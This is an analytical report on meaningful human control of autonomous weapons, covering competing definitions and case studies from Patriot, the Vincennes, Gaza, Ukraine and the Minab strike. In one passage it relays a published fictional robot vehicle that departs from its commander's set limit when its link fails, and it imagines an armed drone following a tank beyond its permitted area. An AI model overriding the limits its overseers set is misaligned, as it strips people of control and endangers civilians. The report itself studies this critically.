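That may be good enough for a conference, where states can endorse a phrase and debate its meaning later, but it doesn't help a commander who has to decide what a drone should do if it loses its communications link.

Suppose the commander launches the drone over farmland at 2 p.m. and allows it to attack even if it loses its link. The commander knows that the model sometimes labels harvesters as tanks, has a report from noon that the farm is empty, and has set the drone to fly home at 3 p.m. Jamming cuts the link at 2:20. At 2:35 the drone dives on a vehicle that the model has labelled a tank. Whether the commander was in control can't depend on what the vehicle turns out to be, because the drone could hit a real tank by luck.

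### A decision for every attack

Under the strictest definition, a person must judge each attack as it happens. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, published minimum conditions for human control, which Horowitz and Scharre reproduce. The commander must be fully aware of the target area and able to react to anything that has changed since planning. Someone must think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider the target and the likely harm. There must also be a quick way to call the attack off. The advocacy group Article 36 has similarly called for people to reason legally and morally before each attack.

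The main reason for being this strict is that information goes out of date. Suppose the chance that a farm vehicle enters the search area in any ten minutes is 2%. By 2:35, the chance that at least one has entered since the noon report is about 27%. If the drone kept flying until 10 p.m., that chance would reach 70%. An operator watching the camera might notice the vehicle, but the commander has only the noon report.

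Roff and Moyes add the legal argument that the duty to take precautions applies to each attack separately. If one order could cover a whole day of strikes across a district, the commander would know very little about any of them, and the duty would become a formality. They would therefore forbid a weapon to move from one attack to the next without a person's order.

Under the 2014 conditions, the commander loses control at 2:20, because nobody can see the area or call the drone back. Article 36's original conditions give the same result, since nobody knows why the drone has picked this vehicle. Roff and Moyes's rule is harder to apply. The drone has only one warhead, so it cannot move on to a second attack. They also allow another system or process to carry out the timely intervention they call for, so the 3 p.m. limit might count. The answer then depends on whether the order at 2 p.m. was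 specific enough to count as a decision to make this attack. They admit that nobody has settled how large an area or how long a period a single attack can cover.

Horowitz and Scharre object that a strict reading would rule out weapons that armies have used without controversy for generations. Nobody can recall a stone after slinging it, and commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. Many homing missiles would also fail, because the pilot can't call them back. At least 30 countries have defences that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets under human supervision, often too fast for a person to approve each shot. If almost no weapon in history has met a standard, we can't use it to identify what is new about autonomy.

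Supporters of strict control can reply that most homing missiles chase a target a person has already picked, and reach it before much can change. Missiles that find their own targets have been more controversial than the objection implies. The original version of Britain's Brimstone searched for vehicles inside a box its user had drawn on the map. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. A strict standard would still need an exception for missile shields.

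### Limits set before launch

Wood (2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*) calls the strict reading of human control a "ban in disguise". If control means that a person takes part in every attack, then by definition nobody can control an autonomous weapon. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, 2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, so requiring such control would amount to banning them.

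Wood argues that people can control a weapon by deciding in advance where, when and against what it may act. Some limits are physical, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Others concern how it selects targets. Its users might require several sensors to agree, or load a list of markings that identify what it must not attack. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farms, or send it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their vehicles. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that control requires people in the policy loop.

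On this view, the commander still has control at 2:35 because they understood the model's weakness, checked the farm and limited the flight to an hour. They would have control even if the weapon hit a harvester. Wood likens a soldier who sends a weapon against every armoured vehicle in a grid square, knowing it might hit a bulldozer, to one who throws a grenade into a building that might contain civilians. Both soldiers control their weapons, even though they don't control all the consequences. Launching over farmland in the afternoon might still be reckless, but in Wood's terms the commander would be misusing their control rather than lacking it.

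On Wood's account, more human involvement can also mean less control. A weapon extends people's will if they decide what they want and understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do. Software can weaken their control if they defer to its recommendations and stop judging for themselves. An operator who approves every label may therefore have less control than the commander of a jammed drone. But the experiments in the previous section suggest that such deference is by no means inevitable, since trainee officers largely ignored the labels they saw.

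Wood says that a person who blindly fires a gun into the air has meaningful control over the gun but is using it criminally. If this is meaningful control, Wood's standard excludes very little, and it's hard to see why anyone would campaign for it. Wood adds that users must be competent enough to foresee what the weapon will do, which seems to conflict with the gun example. Wood also says that responsible use needs narrow limits on time and area, but doesn't say how narrow.

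Some critics of autonomous weapons have moved part of the way towards this position. In a 2024 essay that Wood quotes, Roff wrote that meaningful human control "is not, and has never been, an argument for direct physical control" over weapons. She described it as processes and rules that people create and govern. Wood finds similar reasoning in Frank Sauer's discussion of "ethical" anti-tank mines. But the 2016 paper required a new legal judgement for each attack, whereas Wood notes that in law an "attack" can be a larger operation made up of many strikes. Much of the remaining dispute is about how much one decision can cover.

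### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its idea of control from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. The process isn't responding to reasons when, for example, someone with a severe fear of open spaces sees every reason to run outside and help an injured neighbour but is unable to do it. The paper treats a weapon and the people around it as one such decision process, and sets two conditions for meaningful control.

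They call one condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also be disposed to give a different answer if the facts were different, so getting the right answer isn't enough. They describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf, so it was never tracking the animal.

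The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understand the system and its moral stakes well enough to answer for what it does. That person need not be in charge at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's automatic systems will leave room to avoid a collision. If the pilot checked properly but the designers made a mistake, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

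Tracking fails for the drone at 2:20. In the earlier example of children on an abandoned tank, the commander would want the drone not to attack. While the link works, the operator may see the children and reject the attack, so the drone and operator together respond to the right reason. After 2:20, the model might give the same label and score whether or not the children are there. This is a failure even if no children are present that afternoon, just as the wolf software was unreliable even when its answers were right. Tracing succeeds because the commander knew about the harvesters and chose the setting. If the commander had left a factory default in place, investigators would have to look for someone involved earlier.

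This account is attractive because it explains why both the jammed drone and the inattentive operator are a problem. Adding a person who approves everything doesn't make the system respond to more reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, but the condition leaves some room for argument. It covers only the reasons relevant in the circumstances, and they accept that a reasonable level of reliability is enough. In a desert without civilians, a drone that reliably recognises tanks might come much closer to meeting the condition, though it would still need to respond to a surrender.

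Wood objects that people control many things that don't track reasons at all. Someone might set an office thermostat early in the morning, forgetting that a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to visit. That person has neglected a duty but still controls the thermostat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had anticipated a similar objection by distinguishing causal control, which a person can have even under the influence of a powerful drug, from the rational control that makes someone morally responsible. Causal control is usually enough for a thermostat, but this doesn't settle the disputed question of whether it is enough for a weapon.

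### Different levels for different weapons

A single standard of human control tends to be too strict for missile shields or too loose for drones that search for targets. The Dutch government, for example, held that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage, which would let a weapon act alone for hours. Graded control avoids this problem by setting a separate requirement for each kind of weapon and use. One version adapts a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

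| Level | What the person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Does not select targets |
| 2 | Chooses which target to attack | Suggests several targets |
| 3 | Approves or rejects the attack | Selects the target |
| 4 | Supervises and can stop the attack | Selects and attacks |
| 5 | Sets the goals before launch | Selects and attacks with no further human involvement |

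Levels 1 and 2 are the default. Armies could use less human control only if states had agreed an exception for that type of target, place and weapon. In every case, humans must be able to prevent a malfunction from killing civilians, be answerable under criminal law, and make the decisions about life and death. Level 3 might be acceptable against crewed vehicles in a desert or ships on the high seas, and Level 4 for a system that only shoots down missiles. Level 5 is acceptable only if the time and area are so limited that the user is really making the targeting decision, as when someone fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks. Learned models, long searches and swarms are all reasons for more human control.

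The drone operates at level 3 until its link fails at 2:20, when it drops to level 5. An hour over farmland is too broad a limit for the commander to keep control. The drone would have needed an exception even if an operator had approved each attack, because it searches for crewed vehicles where civilians live and work.

This caution makes sense if nobody can reliably predict how a learned model will behave among civilians, since it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control. But the exceptions depend on agreement between states. A government could refuse to approve a rival's missile defence system, and a military power that expected this might never join.

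### Control spread over many people

Everyone who shapes a weapon's behaviour has some control over it. Wood cites Merel Ekelhof's research to argue that targeting rules, standard procedures and limits on deployment already spread control over weapons across many people. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides this control among three groups. Designers choose the training data and decide what appears on the operator's screen. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and within what limits. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it if necessary. Operators may have the least control because they contend with fatigue and the machine's speed.

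This approach reflects how armies work. A pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the lawyers, intelligence staff and commanders who selected it. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control, with each person answering for their own part. The approach also draws attention to the stages when people have time to think.

At 2:35 the drone is still under some human control, because the designers' and the commander's decisions limit what it can do. Jamming has removed only the operator's control. But the account sets no threshold below which control stops being meaningful. Almost any weapon has designers and a commander, and Just Security itself warns against assuming that control exists when in practice it may not.

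Spreading control also makes it harder to say who is responsible. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Suppose the vehicle was a harvester and its driver died. The engineers had noted in the manual that the model confuses harvesters with tanks. The commander had relied on the noon report, which was accurate when an analyst wrote it, and the operator had lost the link. Each of them might have a fair defence. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and Roff and Moyes say that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities.

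Some researchers doubt that there is a responsibility gap, because human decisions lead up to every launch. But people can take part in those decisions without any of them knowing enough to deserve blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible when they lacked the relevant kind of control can be unfair and difficult to do in court.

A better reply is that autonomous weapons should be compared with soldiers. A tank gunner who honestly mistook the harvester for a tank would probably not be a war criminal either. Some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, and not all of them are gaps in responsibility created by autonomy. The more worrying case is one in which five people each commit a lapse too small to punish, when the same carelessness by a single gunner would be obvious.

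Tracing partly remedies this, because it requires someone to understand the whole system well enough to answer for it. Horowitz and Scharre similarly want a clearly identifiable person to make the decision to use lethal force. Roff and Moyes would place the main responsibility on whoever most directly connects the information to the weapon, here the commander, but would also hold the wider organisation accountable. They mention Roff's comparison with the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines. Handlers who failed to train these animals properly might be guilty of dereliction of duty. The state could also compensate the driver's family, but that would not establish who had done wrong.

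### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the idea of control. They argue that control implies a supervisor who is always ready to step in, which requires a radio link that the enemy will attack. They also find it paradoxical to build an autonomous machine and then stop it acting alone. Their alternative comes from mission command, a doctrine that many Western armies use to command people. A commander explains what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and subordinates decide how to do it.

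They credit the term to Kate Devitt, who used it in 2023 for a slightly different idea. Devitt modelled hers on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. A commander would likewise approve in advance what a weapon may do in a range of situations. The drone's link-loss setting is a very simple directive of this kind. Under either version, the commander still commands the drone at 2:35, because it is doing what its orders allow, where and when they allow it.

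Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a story that reveals a problem with applying it to weapons. An unarmed robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander's overall purpose is to save the soldier. When the message later arrives, the commander approves.

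An armed drone with the same freedom might be ordered to destroy armour inside the rectangle. If a tank drove out of the rectangle towards a village, a drone that put the commander's purpose ahead of the limit would follow it. The commander's approval or disapproval afterwards would make no difference to the people in the village. The robot vehicle relaxed its limits when the link was down, which is when a weapon's limits matter most.

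Human subordinates can have this freedom partly because they understand the reason for an order and face punishment if they abuse it. Hepworth and colleagues concede that machines cannot share in mutual trust, and that shared understanding between people and machines remains an open research challenge. Even so, they change an earlier analyst's "yes and no" for machines to "yes" on four principles of mission command, including disciplined initiative, partly because of their own fictional vehicle. The story explains what they mean but is not evidence that a machine could do it. The invented drone has only an area, a type of target and a minimum score, so it can't interpret a commander's purpose. Devitt's version suits it better, and being unable to interpret orders may be an advantage in a weapon.

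### Careful and careless launches

The accounts differ less if the commander is careless. Suppose a commander who has never seen the test results sends the same drone out for eight hours on its factory settings, which allow it to attack without the link. Jamming again cuts the link after 20 minutes. The table gives the most natural verdict on each launch after that point.

| Account | Careful launch | Careless launch |
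|---|---|---|
| A decision for every attack | Not controlled; nobody can judge or stop the attack | Not controlled, for the same reason |
| Limits set before launch | Controlled; the commander understood the risks and limited them | Probably not; the commander could not foresee what the drone would do |
| Tracking and tracing | Not controlled; tracking fails | Not controlled; tracking fails, and tracing does not lead to the commander |
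| Graded levels | Not controlled; level 5 over too wide an area | Not controlled |
| Control spread over many people | Partly controlled, by the designers and the commander | Barely controlled; mostly by the designers |
| Human command | Commanded, within set limits | Not commanded in any useful sense; the commander gave no real direction |

Nobody has a good defence of the careless launch, although a human sent the drone into a defined area in both cases. The accounts differ on the careful launch because they differ on whether good planning can replace a person who can respond. Testing could show how often the drone would attack the wrong vehicle in the 40 minutes between losing its link and flying home, but not whether a low error rate makes up for having nobody there to notice the children on the tank.

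### Why the Pentagon writes of judgment

US policy avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Instead, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz and Scharre list the practical requirements that accompanied this wording in the 2012 version, including realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits on operations and protection against tampering.

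Judgment and control do not always occur together. The commander exercised judgment at 2 p.m. but could not affect anything at 2:35. An operator with a stop button has a form of control but may use it without any judgment. The word "appropriate" also lets the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon, and the wording does not mention individual attacks.

Article 36 has played down the difference, listing "appropriate" and "human judgement" among other terms for the same or a similar idea. Negotiators at the United Nations have since combined the two in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suggests they probably did so because some states thought the older phrase had become too political.

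The careful commander could plausibly satisfy the American wording, but the careless one would struggle to, having judged almost nothing. Losing the link at 2:20 would not by itself breach the standard for either commander, if someone had judged beforehand that the drone could be trusted without it.

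## What have accidents and recent wars shown about human control?

On paper, the Patriot crews who went to Iraq in 2003 met the American standard. The US Army had judged the air defence system trustworthy in advance, and operators at the controls could stop it. In less than two weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar detects, for example as aircraft or ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a history of the automatic mode. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, learned that engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a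 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the air is more cluttered and a wrong classification is much more likely.

The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews needed it in the 1991 Gulf War because Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each launch. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. The Army then shortened training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers.

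On 23 March 2003, an air-defence battery's software classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British accident report, the Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information about the wider airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired under rules that allowed self-defence.

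Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at a hostile track, and one launched an interceptor. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F-18 instead of a missile.

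The precaution that followed the first accident thus contributed to the second. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because, in its view, he had enough information to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls that hindsight. He argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, which was to trust the system without question.

That training consisted largely of rote drills. Soldiers qualified by following procedures correctly and had little practice at deciding whether the system was wrong. Automatic mode had also turned them from controllers into monitors. Hawley considers monitoring harder to prepare for, but the Army acted as if it were easier. Official policy already required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and Hawley found that it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated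 weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, a fully automated weapon.

The sequence of events is well documented, but how much each cause contributed is less certain. Hawley had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, so he is not a neutral judge of whether he was right, but the Army's board also criticised the drills. Even a well-trained crew might have shot at the Tornado with a minute to decide, no reply from the aircraft and a poor view of the airspace. Poor training seems to explain the second accident better, because an officer did not know or did not remember what his own order would do.

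After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the rule put Patriot out of action. This did no harm only because there were no more missiles to shoot down. Hawley himself doesn't want automatic mode abolished, because a crew that trusts the system too little could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

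### USS Vincennes, 1988

Requiring a person to decide whether to fire would not necessarily prevent accidents like those involving the Patriot. The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made that decision themselves, and they acted on worse information than the ship's computers had.

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed and recorded a transponder code of a type that civil aircraft use, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain authorised missile fire, and two missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people aboard.

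The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the mistake from the ship's recorded data. An operator had probably picked up a military transponder signal from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas and attributed it to the airliner. The large screens in the command centre did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small display to see whether an aircraft was climbing. A crew member who checked the airline timetable missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged him, but the other reports all indicated a fighter.

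Investigators suggested that the crew had fitted the data to the attack they expected. The crew had reasons to expect one, and waiting too long to respond could have meant losing the ship. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the ship failed to defend itself.

The data recordings make this account unusually reliable on what the crew saw and reported. It is less reliable on the wider circumstances, because the Navy was investigating itself and the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters.

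The case is good evidence against assuming that human override makes a weapon safer, because people can introduce errors even when the data are correct. But it does not show that Aegis would have held fire if it had been operating automatically. The system had measured the aircraft's height but had not identified the aircraft. An automatic rule to fire at anything that approached and ignored warnings could have killed the same passengers. Showing an arrow beside each aircraft on the big screen to indicate whether it was climbing or descending might have helped more than giving either the crew or the system more control over the decision to fire.

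### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Patriot and Vincennes crews had minutes or less to decide because they thought an attack was coming. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence staff allegedly spent seconds on each target, even though the targets were not about to attack them.

The Israeli military has publicly described Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year.

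Evidence about Lavender, which scores people, is more contested. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army allowed wide use of the list early in the war after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. Some said they spent around 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

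If the 90% figure held across the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people should not have been on it. Confirming that the target was male would catch women the software had listed by mistake, but not a man who had inherited a militant's phone. A longer look at the same evidence might also have missed him, so what the reviewer checks matters at least as much as the 20 seconds spent checking.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Guardian then pointed to a 2023 talk in which an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool that started from known members of a group and looked for similar people. He also said that people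 made the decisions. If that tool was Lavender or something like it, "database" is an incomplete description. The talk does not show how long anyone spent reviewing a target in 2023 or 2024.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the military was describing its directives and the officers were describing what they did. The 20 seconds may also have covered only one stage, with other staff later estimating civilian harm or approving the bomb. Without logs of individual strikes, outsiders can't tell how common the short reviews were or how many of the dead were wrongly marked.

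A New York Times investigation in December 2024, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that Israel had loosened its limits on civilian deaths at the start of the war. This supports another claim in Abraham's report, that commanders accepted many more civilian deaths than before. Even when software identifies a suspected militant, commanders decide how many civilians may be killed in the strike.

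An officer can distrust software and still approve its output if superiors have approved the list and want targets quickly. The reported rubber-stamping therefore does not necessarily contradict the experiment in which Israeli military personnel preferred information from human officers. Shereshevsky, one of the experiment's researchers, worries more about the scale of attacks than about officers deferring to software. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. Software that removes this practical limit could allow far more destruction even if every target were lawful. He offers this as theory and leaves open whether Israel would have destroyed much less of Gaza without the software.

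### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming is the main pressure towards autonomy. A pilot steers a small attack drone by live video, which tends to fail near the target because jammers are strongest there and trees or buildings block the signal as the drone descends. With last-mile guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still good, and the software follows that part of the image until impact.

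A person has therefore seen and chosen the target. If the link fails, nobody can call the drone off when a civilian car pulls up beside the target, or notice if the software's lock slips from a tank to the barn behind it. The period without contact is usually short compared with the 40 minutes that the careful commander's drone in the previous section spent on its own. The drone company Auterion advertises software that can lock on from up to a kilometre away, a distance that a drone flying at 100 km/h covers in 36 seconds.

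The most widely cited performance estimate comes from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need fewer than one and a half drones per hit instead of nearly seven. That would explain the demand for autonomous guidance, but the estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and developers have an interest in reporting high hit rates. It also doesn't cover strikes on the wrong object, for which an army would need a separate figure.

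Bondar estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones, or roughly one in 200. In July 2025 Auterion announced a Pentagon-funded order to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year. Purchases and orders do not show how many attacks the software completed, and both figures are old for a war in which designs change within months. The figures support the claim that last-mile guidance spread quickly from a small base, but not the common claim that autonomous drones were already doing most of the killing.

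There is less evidence about drones that search for a target without a pilot. Ukrainian military intelligence examined wrecks of Russia's V2U drone in 2025, found a small computer suited to running recognition models, and said that the drone could pick its own targets. The parts show what the drone might be able to do, but not whether software or a person chose the target in a particular attack, or how often the drone chose badly. The drone also destroys much of the evidence when it hits.

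Both armies have also adopted a way to resist jamming that does not rely on autonomy: drones controlled through a long trailing optical fibre, whose signal radio jamming cannot block. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, but the pilot keeps the video feed until the end of the flight.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Officials have credited Maven with speeding up the American campaign against Iran. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and had compressed targeting "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". These are presumably different tasks, but he defined neither. In the statement, he also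 argued for extending AI-enabled warfare across the department, but he gave no error rate and did not mention Minab.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in southern Iran. The conflict research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Death tolls attributed to Iranian state media range from 155 to 182.

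The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International satellite analysis reported by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary findings that the United States was responsible and that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the outline with two other sources, and *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that a formal inquiry had begun. The outlets' sources were unnamed and may have seen the same assessment, so the three reports may not be independent.

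Later reports, summarised in a letter from 25 senators (U.S. Senate, 2026), described earlier chances to catch the mistake. As early as 2019 an analyst had noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. Three sources told CNN that, for "expediency", staff had also ignored repeated alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

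Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to an official admission. In May he told a House committee that his staff had checked 39 reported strikes on Iranian schools and health facilities, and that only Minab "correlated" with a US strike, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. He also said the school was on an active cruise missile base, which made the inquiry "more complex than the average strike", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Investigators had submitted their findings in April. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released the findings.

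Much less is known about AI's part.

| Claim | Basis | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Maven helped US forces strike thousands of targets | Stanley, testifying to Congress | Official, but without details of individual strikes |
| Old data put the school on the target list | Officials who spoke to The New York Times and others | Consistent reports of unreleased findings |
| Staff ignored software alerts about old data | CNN's three sources | Unnamed sources only |
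| AI picked out the school | Lawmakers' questions and critics' suspicions | No public evidence |
| AI's speed left too little time for checks | Critics' inference from the pace of the campaign | Plausible, but not established |

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Suspicion had fallen on AI partly because of the Pentagon's public fight with Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed people. That fits the account of an uncorrected database. But the sources are anonymous, and blaming either humans or AI is too simple, because people may have taken an old record from a database, looked at it in Maven and dismissed an automatic alert.

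*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical article in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. If so, Maven probably had some role in the Minab strike. But it would also have had a role in nearly every correct strike, so its involvement is weak evidence of what went wrong at Minab.

The inference about speed is harder to judge. Minab was a fixed site struck on the first day, and the senators note that the administration had spent weeks planning. Suppose planners had 1,000 targets ready for that day and wanted an hour's fresh check of each. Twenty-five people working eight-hour days could have finished in five days. On those assumptions, there was time to check, and somebody chose to use it for other things. But the real list of candidates may have been much longer, and when software keeps producing targets, an hour for each can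 seem like more than planners can spare. The reported "expediency" is compatible with both a decision not to use the available time and pressure from the number of targets.

More software might have prevented the strike. A program that compared each target with recent satellite images and public websites could have flagged the wall or the school's page. The Decoder observes that AI is supposed to close gaps like the one between the two databases. But joining databases also creates a new risk, because a wrong entry in the companion platform, which Stanley described as a "single source of truth", would mislead every office at once.

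### What the cases share, and what they leave out

In the two Patriot shootdowns, on the Vincennes and apparently at Minab, people had the authority to stop the attack but no reliable way to learn that they should. Sometimes the right information was already in a machine. The Aegis system on the Vincennes had the airliner's altitude, and a Pentagon tool reportedly contained the note about the school. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had no information that good. Another person approving the attack would have helped only if that person had seen something different or been more willing to doubt what everyone else saw.

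Gaza may belong with these cases if the officers' accounts are right. Ukraine mostly does not, because the public evidence there is about how often drones hit their targets, and no inquiry as detailed as those into the Patriot and Vincennes incidents explains how a drone strike went wrong.

Secrecy keeps information even from the people who are supposed to oversee these systems. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* refers to the use of AI in the war with Iran. In the same report, Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that there was a human in the loop. He may be right, but the Vincennes also had a human in the loop when it shot down an airliner. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human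 approval might not be enough to ensure control. Unless Congress can see the records of strikes, it has to decide largely on trust whether to believe the assurances or the warnings.

The known failures are also an unrepresentative sample. An air force notices when it loses one of its own jets, and an airliner's passenger list makes its loss hard to miss, but investigators may never learn of a strike on the wrong lorry on an empty road. Near misses and correct refusals to fire are even less visible. Suppose operators overrule a weapon 100 times, preventing a wrongful attack in 90 cases and causing one in the other 10. Accident reports would cover only the 10, so a historian relying on them would conclude that overruling the machine always ends badly. Such reports also leave out the occasions when software stopped a person from making a mistake.

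The cases can therefore show how control breaks down, but not how often, or whether people prevent more wrongful attacks than they cause. To find out, an army would have to record the recommendations its officers rejected as well as those they approved, and later investigate a random sample of each. The public record of these wars includes no such data.

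## Why is control hard to keep, and what strengthens it?

Researchers know more about why people lose control of weapons than about how often it happens. Some causes are physical, such as a jammed radio. Others come from how armies staff and run their headquarters, which they could change if they were willing to pay for the changes.

### Too little time, too many targets

People may have too little time to decide because the deadline is short or because many decisions are waiting, but extra staff help only with the backlog. A missile that flies at one kilometre a second and appears on radar 60 kilometres away leaves a crew of any size one minute to respond. Commanders can prepare for such cases only by deciding beforehand what the weapon may fire at.

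Handing a fast task to a computer can be safer. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably than they can. The pilots remain responsible for the aircraft. Unlike combat, however, catapult launches vary little and involve no enemy trying to deceive the computer.

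The number of people needed to keep up with the queue depends on how long each review takes. Suppose the headquarters software recommends 1,000 targets a day. At 10 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 167 hours, or 14 people working 12-hour shifts. At 30 minutes each, it takes 42 people. At the 20 seconds that some Israeli officers reported, one person could approve all 1,000 in under six hours.

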